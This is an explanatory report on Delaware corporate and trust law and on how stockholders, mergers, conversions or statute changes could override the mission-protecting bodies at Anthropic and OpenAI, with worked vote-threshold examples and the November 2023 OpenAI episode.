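# Who can override the bodies that protect an AI company's mission? Amendment clauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the lesson of November 2023

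## What are mission-protecting structures, and why does it matter who can change them?

A mission-protecting structure is a legal arrangement that gives people with no financial stake in a company power over it, so that the company's stated purpose can prevail when it conflicts with profit. Two leading AI developers have one. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit now named the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects most of the directors. No settled term covers both bodies, so this report calls each a "guardian".

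A guardian's power depends on documents that people can change. An override is a vote or other act that changes or ends the guardian's powers without the guardian's consent. Very large sums are now at stake in who can do this and how easily. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offer price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

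### How a company is ordinarily controlled

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated under Delaware law. A Delaware corporation has two basic documents, a charter and bylaws. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, founds the company and is filed with the state. The bylaws rank below the charter and contain more routine rules, such as how the company chooses its officers.

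Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the business or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders do not own and run the company, as the law textbook at Open Casebook points out, but they elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director without giving a reason. The board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive by majority vote. Some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. For most purposes, though, whoever holds a majority of the votes controls the company through the directors they elect.

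This chain gives directors a strong reason to put stockholders first. When Anthropic announced its Trust, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter is an example of this pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

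Since 2013, Delaware has offered a partial way out through the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held that PBC directors who approve a sale of control need not get the most money for stockholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) describes the ruling as settling a new question. Directors in the position Gadinis imagined could therefore turn the offer down if their company were a PBC.

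But the PBC form changes what directors may consider without changing who chooses them. If a board puts the mission ahead of a profitable deal, the stockholders can replace it with one that won't. Anthropic said it wanted more than PBC status because the form lets directors consider the public but leaves them answerable only to stockholders.

Delaware law also allows a charter to give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect some of the directors, and only those holders can then vote to remove those directors without cause. A single share of a special class can therefore carry the right to elect most of the board, and the owners of all the other shares cannot vote those directors out without cause. But they may still be able to change the charter that created the special share, which is why amendment clauses matter so much.

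### Why AI developers wanted a guardian

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By March 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They knew of no legal structure that struck the right balance between raising that capital and serving the mission (OpenAI, 2019). In the same announcement, they said they feared that machines would pursue badly specified goals, that malicious people would subvert working systems, and that the economy would grow out of control without making human lives better.

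Investors who supply billions of dollars ordinarily get to vote for a company's directors. If one of the company's AI systems then turned out to be dangerous, the people with the most to lose from stopping it would have chosen the directors who decide whether to do so.

Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI, made an economic argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over price and terms. Anthropic reasoned that the usual rules of corporate control serve the public less well as externalities grow, and it expected those of AI to be unprecedented, while laws and social norms lagged behind the technology. It expected its Trust to stay out of everyday commercial decisions and act in rare,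 extreme cases, for example by making sure that the company's leaders evaluate a new model for catastrophic risks when being first to market would be more profitable.

Neither company set out to do without profit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led technically and commercially. A body protecting the mission under this approach has to restrain a company whose growth it also wants, which is harder than simply opposing it.

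### A nonprofit owner and a trust with special stock

In the older of the two forms, a nonprofit controls a for-profit company. Members of a charity's board cannot take a share of its earnings, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, but investors in a business the charity controls can share in that business's earnings. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the business. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in it, and those members could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Today the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also held 26% of the company's stock when the present arrangement began in October 2025. Shared directors weaken the separation between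 the two bodies. At that date, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, though one of the seven was due to leave it within a year.

Anthropic is a PBC in which a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds special stock. It is a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve a purpose rather than look after property for named people. Its purpose is the same as the company's: the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the Trust elect four of the seven directors. The company picked the first trustees, and the original design had them serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The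 CEO?* points out; it has to work through the directors it elects and removes. The Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, also holds special stock. It has 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. That vote covers the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose.

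### How a protection can end

A guardian can lose its hold in at least six ways, and a formal vote is necessary for only some of them.

1. Stockholders or directors amend the text. Anthropic's charter before the listing, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes, had one route to amendment through the holders of 85% of the general vote, with the Trust's own votes left out of the count. A requirement of this kind, well above one half, is a supermajority. It also creates a blocking share, since holders of just over 15% could stop the change by refusing. As for the company's new terms, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads them as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

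2. Someone else takes the guardian's place. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that a holder with no commitment to its mission acquires the Class T stock, as the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. The wording would survive, in other words, but the people who were meant to give it force would be gone.

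3. The company converts or merges. OpenAI's arrangement of 2019 capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest, and reserved everything above the cap for the nonprofit. When the business became a PBC in 2025, ordinary stock replaced the capped returns. The nonprofit kept control, so this was the loss of one protection and not of all. Since 2020, Delaware law has not required a special supermajority for a company to convert into or out of PBC status, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains, though a company can write a higher threshold into its own charter. A merger can have a similar effect if the surviving company has a different charter.

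4. People or assets go elsewhere. A guardian controls a legal entity and has no hold on where its staff choose to work. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders once worked at OpenAI, and TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how they left in 2021 and built a rival. OpenAI's nonprofit board had no say in what the new company did. Employees who find a guardian too cautious can leave by the same door.

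5. The guardian never uses its power. Suppose that a group of trustees re-elects, year after year, whichever directors the chief executive suggests. Every document stays as it was. From outside it is hard to tell such a group from one that has examined the company closely and found nothing to object to.

6. The guardian yields. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the legal power to do, and reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and its own staff.

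Careful drafting can make amendment, replacement and conversion very difficult. It does much less to prevent departures, inaction or surrender, and may make them more likely, because people who badly want a different outcome and cannot get it by a vote will look for another way. Amendment clauses are therefore worth reading closely, but they are only part of what protects a mission.

The text that is hardest to change is not always the best one. Anthropic called its Trust an experiment and wrote that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". It therefore included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues present the same provisions as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. OpenAI's leaders likewise wrote in 2019 that they might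 revise their structure as the world changed. It is sensible to want these options, but stockholders can use the same clause to correct a faulty guardian or to get rid of an inconvenient one, whether the threshold is 75% or 85%.

### Legal power and practical power

Legal power is power that a court would uphold. A judge deciding which of two boards is lawful will look to the statute, the charter and the bylaws, not to which board the staff prefers. In a case about who may direct a company's affairs, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery said that "the statute prevails" when it conflicts with market practice.

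Practical power depends on what other people will go along with. To stop the release of a model against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees of Anthropic's Trust would have to remove the directors who supported the release and elect others. The new directors, with four votes of seven, would order a halt and, if the chief executive refused, appoint someone else. The Trust and the board have the legal right to take these steps, assuming that nobody has overridden the Trust in the meantime. The new chief executive would then need customers to keep paying, suppliers to keep delivering computing power, and engineers to keep coming to work, which no charter can oblige them to do.

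If Anthropic's board gave up a large share of revenue for the sake of the mission, the company would soon depend on the patience of investors and suppliers. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, as The Tech Portal reported. Its cash and short-term investments were $131.8 billion at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments but only a small part of the rest. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

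Legal power brings some practical power. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board, whether or not anyone at the exchange shares the Trust's aims. Banks and contractors generally want the signature of whoever the lawful board has appointed. Staff and investors have more freedom. They can leave, sell or withhold new money, and those who own stock have a direct interest in how a dispute ends.

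In November 2023, several investors and some clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that he said it could not. That answer could reassure an investor. But someone who wanted the Trust to be able to remove a chief executive over a safety dispute would need to know whether Israel was ruling out the dismissal or its reversal.

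Both Anthropic and OpenAI face the question of whether a guardian's legal power can survive without practical power behind it. Reasonable observers could disagree. Legal power may win if its holders can wait, because only the lawful board can sign contracts, issue stock and hire, and most people eventually deal with whoever can do those things. But a guardian that has lost the staff and the investors controls little more than a name and some contracts, and its members may realize this and give way long before a court could rule.

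## How permanent can the law make such a structure?

Delaware law gives every corporation a standing power to amend its charter in as many respects as it wishes. A clause that simply declared a guardian permanent would conflict with that power, and a company would be unwise to rely on one. A company can instead require the consent of people who are likely to refuse a change. How well this works depends on how many routes to change the drafters thought of, because a charter amendment is only one of them.

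### Amending a charter

Under Section 242 of the General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board of directors must first adopt a resolution that contains the proposed amendment, declares it advisable and puts it to a meeting of stockholders. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, even if nearly all of them want the change.

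This helps a guardian that elects most of the board, because directors it chose would have to propose any amendment that took away its power. But directors owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders, not just to whoever elected them, and some may come to think the guardian is wrong.

The stockholders then vote. The amendment needs a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote on it. This is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast, because unvoted shares count against the amendment. If holders of 60% of the shares vote, more than five-sixths of those shares must be in favor.

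Some amendments also need a class vote, a separate majority vote among the holders of one class of stock. Section 242 requires one if the amendment would change the number of shares the company may issue in that class, change their par value (a nominal price fixed in the charter), or alter the class's powers, preferences or special rights for the worse. The class gets this vote even if its shares ordinarily carry none. A guardian that holds the only share of its class can therefore veto any amendment that would remove its right to elect directors.

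The guardian's veto may fail in two ways. First, a charter can let a majority of all the stock decide how many shares a class contains, if the clause predates the issue of that class or the class agreed to it. The company could then create 100 more of the guardian's shares and issue them to somebody else, who could outvote the guardian within its own class. Second, if a guardian elects four of seven directors and an amendment adds two seats for other stockholders to fill, the guardian still elects four but loses its majority. A court would have to decide whether the amendment altered the guardian's powers or only made them less effective. Drafters can avoid both problems by fixing the number of shares and letting the guardian elect a majority of the board, whatever the board's size.

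A class vote also doesn't fully protect the mission. It lets the guardian block changes that other people want, but the guardian can still agree to its own weakening.

The other main tool is the supermajority clause. Section 102(b)(4), reprinted in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action by stockholders, one class of them, or directors. The statute sets no upper limit, so a charter could require 85%, 95% or every share. In a listed company with many thousands of stockholders, a unanimity requirement would make the protected terms nearly permanent, including any mistakes the drafters made.

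Section 242(b)(4) provides that a clause requiring a supermajority vote can be altered or repealed only by that same vote. Without this rule, holders of 51% could delete the 85% requirement and then delete the guardian it protects.

### Changing a charter by merger

A company can merge with another under section 251 of the same law, and the merger can change its charter in three ways. The merger agreement can amend the charter of the company that survives. It can make the other company's charter the surviving one, so that the first company's charter lapses. Or the two companies can consolidate into a new company, whose charter replaces both old ones.

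The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* requires each company's board to approve a merger agreement, and ordinarily requires approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock too. But section 251 does not require a class vote, so a company that wants to remove a class's special rights without the class's consent can try to do it through a merger.

Chancellor Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a transaction of this kind in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989). Time Incorporated had bought about half of Warner's common stock for cash and planned to acquire the rest by merger. A subsidiary of Chris-Craft owned a class of Warner preferred stock, which the merger would turn into preferred stock of Time. One clause of Warner's charter required a two-thirds vote of the preferred holders to "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision in a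 way that hurt them. Another required the same vote to "alter or change" the rights of their stock in a way that hurt them. Warner conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the exchange would do so.

Allen held that they had no vote. He reasoned that the harm came from the conversion of their shares, which section 251 permits, and that the change to Warner's charter was incidental to that conversion. He also decided that the "alter or change" clause did not cover mergers. The clause closely resembled the class-vote rule in section 242, which corporate law experts understood not to cover mergers, and the drafters had dealt with mergers by name elsewhere in the same document. He relied on the "bedrock doctrine of independent legal significance", under which a transaction that satisfies one section of the corporation statute is valid even if the parties could have reached the same result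 under another section with stricter requirements. Delaware judges were still citing the decision in 2026.

Nine years later, in *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result on slightly different wording. Avatex, which was in poor financial health, created a subsidiary called Xetava and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Xetava would survive, take the name Avatex, and have no preferred stock. The old preferred holders would get about 73% of the new common stock, although they claimed that their shares represented all of the company's value. One series of the preferred had the right to approve, by a two-thirds vote, any amendment, alteration or repeal of the charter that harmed that series, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

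The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and ruled for the company, but the Supreme Court reversed. The judges thought "repeal" described the merger's effect well, because the old charter would become a legal nullity. They also reasoned that no old charter survives a consolidation for anyone to amend, so drafters who used the word "consolidation" must have meant to cover cases in which the charter disappears. Another series of Avatex preferred stock had a similar right without the phrase about mergers, and on the court's reading its holders had no class vote on the same merger.

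The court then told future drafters that a clause mentioning only amendment, alteration or repeal gives the class no vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote on a merger that harms the holders by removing or rewriting the protective terms. A clause that gives the class a vote on any merger is broader. Courts will not add omitted rights, because special rights of stock must be clearly expressed.

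### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each and one guardian share, whose only vote under the charter is to elect four of the seven directors. The owners of 620 ordinary shares want to remove the guardian, and so do four directors, one of whom the guardian elected.

They try an amendment first. It gets 620 ordinary votes, more than the 501 it needs, but it also needs a majority of the guardian's class. The amendment fails because the guardian votes the only share in that class against it.

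The board then forms a subsidiary whose charter provides for ordinary shares only. The company merges into the subsidiary, and every old share, including the guardian's, becomes one ordinary share of the new company. The merger again needs 501 votes and gets 620. The guardian has no class vote on a merger, so it ends up with one vote out of 1,001 and no directors of its own.

Now suppose that the original charter required the guardian's consent to any amendment, alteration or repeal of its rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The merger would eliminate the document that contains those rights, which is a repeal under *Avatex*. If the guardian refuses consent, the merger fails, even if the holders of all 1,000 ordinary shares vote for it.

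A supermajority clause can have the same gap. If the charter required 75% of the vote for amendments but did not mention mergers, shareholders with 620 votes could still approve a merger even though they could not amend the charter.

Even the *Avatex* wording may not be enough for a guardian. The investors in that case accepted that it gave them no vote on a merger that paid them off in cash. Investors can tolerate that gap because they ultimately want money. But a guardian whose share carries no right to profits would receive a few dollars and lose its power to protect the mission. A court might recognize the difference, but a guardian's lawyers would do better to ask for a vote on every merger.

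The Delaware Supreme Court decided only what the stock terms meant and did not rule on claims that the directors had acted unfairly. A merger whose only purpose is to strip a guardian of its power might therefore be challenged on other grounds, if someone has the right to sue.

### When the legislature changes the rules

A company can also lose a protection without voting on anything, because Section 394 of the General Corporation Law makes the statute, including later amendments, part of every Delaware company's charter. The rules for public benefit corporations, for example, changed substantially in seven years.

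| In force from | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being a PBC |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class, including non-voting shares | Two-thirds of each class, including non-voting shares |
| August 2015 | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock with a vote | Two-thirds of the outstanding stock with a vote |
| July 2020 | Majority of the outstanding stock with a vote | Majority of the outstanding stock with a vote |

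The original figures come from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which created the PBC. The legislature evidently thought that stockholders needed more protection when a company became a PBC than when it stopped being one. Stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC could also ask a court to value their shares and make the company pay them that amount, but the act gave no such right to those who opposed giving up PBC status.

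In 2015 the Delaware legislature loosened the rules for both becoming and ceasing to be a PBC, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015). Leaving still required a two-thirds vote, but the later text, in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), counts all the voting stock together. The 2013 wording required every class to approve, so a guardian with the only share of a class could have kept the company a PBC by refusing its consent. After 2015 the PBC rules no longer gave it that veto.

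The 2020 amendments then lowered the vote required to become or stop being a PBC from two-thirds to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). They took effect when the governor signed them on 16 July. Lawyers mostly welcomed them as a way to bring more companies in. The law firm Potter Anderson titled its client note *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), and the firm WSGR links the form's growing popularity to the falling barriers. But the amendments also made it easier to leave, and they removed the special two-thirds vote for rewriting a PBC's stated purpose, so a company can now keep the label and change the mission by an ordinary charter amendment.

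When the statutory two-thirds vote requirement ended that day, only PBCs that had written it into their own charters kept it. Section 242(b)(4) still protected those charter clauses from repeal by a smaller vote. For the same reason, a guardian's class vote is safer in the charter than in the statute alone.

The legislature can even settle what a charter clause means without changing its wording. One example is technical and has little to do with guardians. Section 242 now has an easier voting rule for changing the number of authorized shares in listed companies. Under an amendment in force since 1 August 2026, a common type of charter clause on share numbers opts a company out of that rule only if it does so expressly.

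### Moving to another state

A company can also leave Delaware law by merging into a corporation formed in another state or by converting directly into one. Conversion used to require the consent of every stockholder. In 2022 the legislature lowered the requirement to approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock, after the board adopts a resolution.

A company can avoid a supermajority clause by converting, as *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk* (2024) shows. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter that required a two-thirds vote to amend certain provisions. It planned to become a Nevada corporation and replace that charter with a Nevada one. A stockholder argued that this needed a two-thirds vote. The Court of Chancery held that a simple majority was enough, because the clause covered amendments and a conversion takes place under a different section of the law.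 *Warner* had relied on the same reasoning 35 years earlier.

Once a company has moved, the new state's statute supplies the rules on amendments, class votes and directors' duties. To protect itself, a guardian needs a veto over conversions as well as mergers, and preferably over a sale of substantially all the company's assets, since the buyer could be a new company with a different charter. The phrase "or otherwise" might cover some of these transactions, but after *Trade Desk* it would be rash to rely on it.

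### Charitable assets

Nonprofit law works almost the other way round. The text is easier to change, and the property is much harder to divert.

Most nonprofits have no stockholders. Under section 242, a majority of a nonstock corporation's governing body can amend its charter alone, unless the charter also requires the approval of its members. On a board of eight, five people can rewrite the organization's purpose. Here too, the charter can require more than a majority, and the rule against repealing a supermajority clause by a smaller vote also applies.

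But changing the purpose does not by itself free the assets. Property a charity received for one purpose must generally continue to serve it, though states apply this rule with varying strictness. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal did not allow a nonprofit to lease out its Los Angeles hospital and spend the rent on clinics. Clinics were a good cause, but the nonprofit's founding document had committed its assets to running a hospital. A board can't redirect charitable property simply by voting, but a court can redirect it to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, usually when the original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. Federal tax law also requires a tax-exempt charity that closes to leave its assets to another exempt purpose or to government.

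If every director of a charity agrees to abandon its mission, a state attorney general can still object. No charter clause gives an ordinary company protection this strong, because a PBC's directors and stockholders can abandon its mission if they all agree.

The lock applies to the value of the charity's property, but not necessarily to its control of a business. If a charity sells a controlling stake in an AI company for its full value of $10 billion, it must still spend the money on its mission, but the buyer now controls the company. A charity whose purpose is to make AI safe could argue that no sum of money replaces control over the people who build it, so even a sale at a fair price might be a breach. That argument, which depends on how specifically the charity's documents describe its purpose, was one reason the terms of OpenAI's restructuring mattered so much.

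### Purpose trusts

A purpose trust falls between a company and a charity in how permanent it is. Its trustees cannot abandon the purpose just because they have changed their minds. The creator of an ordinary trust can reserve a power to amend its terms. Without that power, a change generally needs the beneficiaries' agreement or a court order. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to ask, so its permanence depends heavily on the amendment clause in the trust agreement.

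Anthropic's Trust relies on Delaware's purpose trust statute, as Morley and colleagues explain, and a Delaware trust institution serves as its administrative trustee, with narrow powers, to keep it under Delaware's courts and law. But the right of the Trust's Class T stock to elect directors comes from Anthropic's charter. So although trust law can require the trustees to use that stock well, it cannot stop an amendment or merger that ends this right.

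According to the lawyers who designed the Trust, the trust agreement, the charter and the main agreements between the Trust and the company were originally designed to follow the same amendment procedures. The trustees could make a material change together with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Under the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders large enough to change the powers of the stock could also change the Trust.

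## How could stockholders override Anthropic's Trust before the company went public?

Before Anthropic went public, its stockholders could not remove the Trust by an ordinary majority vote. Under the charter in force in 2024, changing the Trust's powers required a large stockholder vote and the approval of 75% of the board. The Trust was about to gain the right to elect most of that board. The trust agreement, which Anthropic did not publish, may have given stockholders an easier way to override the Trust.

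### The design of 2023

Anthropic planned for a body to protect its mission before the Trust existed. In 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early sale of stock to investors. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company looked for weaknesses in the legal structure and considered candidates. When it closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust. At the same time it created a board seat for the Series C investors and later investors.

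The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones, according to Morley and colleagues. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It wanted a gradual start partly so it could correct mistakes in an untested design. It also thought a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that checks and balances matter more once a company has large effects on society.

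The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027, or for eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust gained the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November 2024, according to AI Lab Watch, a blog by Zach Stein-Perlman. Investors' money had brought the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

Anthropic's Class T stock also entitled the Trust to advance notice of some major actions. From July 2024, the company had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of all votes. Stein-Perlman thought he would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he admitted he didn't know what downsides that would have for the company. The notice gave the trustees no veto, but they could use the five days to lobby the directors they had elected or to replace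 them. This would help the Trust a good deal if it elected three of the five directors, but very little if it elected only one.

A separate agreement let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company could refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the expense would clearly exceed the benefit. The trustees also had to consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee, but the trustees made the final decision.

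### Three ways to change the Trust

The failsafe is the only one of the three amendment routes in the original design that counts as an override, because it let a supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees. The other two routes needed the trustees' agreement. One also needed the stockholders' agreement, while the other needed the directors' and was available only until the Trust could elect a majority of the board. Morley and colleagues don't explain this time limit, but the likely reason is that trustees who elected most of the directors could choose people who would approve whatever the trustees proposed.

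Anthropic expected to make most adjustments with the trustees' agreement. It justified the override on the grounds that the Trust's design was untested, while its lawyers justified it as a way to protect stockholders against the trustees. The first reason weakens as the company learns how the design works, but the second is a reason to keep an override forever, because trustees can make bad decisions at any time.

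Both accounts said the required supermajority would rise, but neither gave a number. Anthropic reasoned that it would later have more experience and less need to revise the structure, and that the stakes would be higher.

### The votes the charter required

The numbers became public in June 2024, when Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the relevant part on AI Lab Watch. The charter defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold" for changes to the Trust's stock, and stockholders could reach it in either of two ways.

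The first way was to count votes separately in three groups: the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock, and all other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays out money.) The second way was to count all the company's votes together.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
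| Test by groups: founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Test by groups: Series A preferred | Majority | At least 50% |
| Test by groups: other voting preferred | Majority | At least 75% |
| Or: all votes together | At least 75% | At least 85% |

A proposal needed to pass only one of the two tests, because the words "either" and "or" join them. To pass the test by groups, it had to win all three groups. Neither test counted non-voting preferred stock, and the count of all votes also excluded the Trust's own votes.

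The higher thresholds took effect one year after the Trust became able to elect a majority of the board. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the Trust had its full power to elect directors, but simple majorities in the three groups were enough to override it. Anthropic had told the public that an override would take "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman called this description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these thresholds, but wondered whether it referred to the trust agreement instead.

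The charter also required at least 75% of the board, or four directors on a full board of five, to approve the change. The table shows how many of those four must be directors the Trust elected, if every other director votes for the change.

| Period | Directors the Trust could elect | Votes needed | Trust-elected directors who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | 1 of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| July to November 2024 | 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
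| From November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Later board of seven, if the 75% rule still applied | 4 of 7 | 6 | 3 |

The Trust could also remove the directors it had elected, so it could replace one who seemed ready to vote for an override, if it found out in time. From November 2024, this power gave the trustees something close to a veto. Stein-Perlman concluded that the board vote would protect the Trust well against charter amendments, but not necessarily against changes to the trust agreement.

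Anthropic later replaced the text he had read. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* cites an amended charter dated 7 May 2026, and the company amended it again that September. The 2024 thresholds may therefore have changed before the listing. Anthropic had revised even its stated purpose once before. Willison (2026) compared the versions that Stein-Perlman had shared and found that later ones replaced the 2021 charter's reference to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" with one to humanity's long-term benefit.

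### Who could block an override

Suppose a company has 1,000 votes, not counting the guardian's. An 85% test requires 850 of them to approve a change. A bloc of 150 cannot stop the change, because the other 850 are just enough, but a bloc of 151 can. Under the earlier 75% test, a bloc needed 251 votes to stop it.

The test by groups instead counts each group's votes separately. Suppose the founders have 300 votes, Series A holders 100, other preferred investors 500, and employees with common stock 100. At the higher thresholds, supporters of an override need 225 votes from the founders, 50 from Series A and 375 from the other investors. That makes 650, or 65% of the total, and the employees' votes don't count. But a small minority can block the change if its votes are all in one group. Founders with 76 votes could do it, and so could Series A holders with 51.

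Founders with 300 votes could also block an override when all votes were counted. But if they had only 120, the other stockholders would have 880 and could override the guardian without any founder's support. The founders therefore had a secure veto only while they held more than 15% of all the votes, and a company that keeps selling voting stock to investors reduces its founders' share towards that threshold.

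Amazon and Google supplied much of Anthropic's money, and Stein-Perlman had worried that they might hold enough shares to help form a supermajority. Amazon's shares turned out to carry no votes. Its quarterly report for early 2026, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock" and says that $8.0 billion of notes, a form of loan to Anthropic, were converting into the same kind of stock. Google's position is less clear. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement describes the holders of its non-voting stock at the listing as primarily "strategic business partners", which would fit Google, but it doesn't name them.

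Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, of which Amazon and Google hold 160 each and everyone else holds 680, and overriding the guardian takes 85% of the votes. If every share votes, Amazon and Google can each block an override alone. If Amazon's and Google's shares have no vote, an override needs 578 of the remaining 680 votes, and 103 can block it.

Suppose also that the founders own 120 of the shares. If everyone votes, they have 12% of the votes and cannot block an override. Once Amazon and Google are excluded from the count, the founders' share rises to 17.6%, which gives them a veto. But an override would then need only 578 shares, less than 58% of the company's stock, instead of 850.

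Non-voting shares therefore protect a guardian from its largest investors but make it more dependent on the founders. This helps the guardian as long as the founders support it. If the founders turn against it, any large investors who want to save it can't vote to do so.

Amazon's actual stake was probably too small to block an 85% vote on its own. The exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement cap it at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), and a 12% holder cannot block such a vote when every share counts. But Amazon had other ways to apply pressure. Cape Fear Advisors report that it had an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more in Anthropic's future funding rounds, and could decide whether to use it without asking any other stockholder.

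### Was the Trust powerless?

In May 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman published a post on AI Lab Watch titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". Anthropic had told the public that stockholders could overrule the trustees, but not how many it would take. He argued that if a few investors held a large fraction of the shares, they might easily reach a supermajority.

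He added that stockholders might never need to hold the vote, because trustees who know that stockholders can strip them of their power may avoid doing anything the stockholders dislike. He also thought the secrecy was a bad sign. Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages, and its choice not to suggested that the percentages would look bad. But he wrote that some other group might need power over the Trust in case the trustees did something illegitimate, and he did not claim that the Trust should be as powerful as possible.

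The argument from secrecy was the weakest of these, since private companies often keep such agreements private even when the terms aren't embarrassing. The argument about deterrence was better, and publishing the thresholds did not refute it. A high threshold makes the threat of an override less credible, but trustees who would need a few founders to protect them still have a reason to keep those founders happy.

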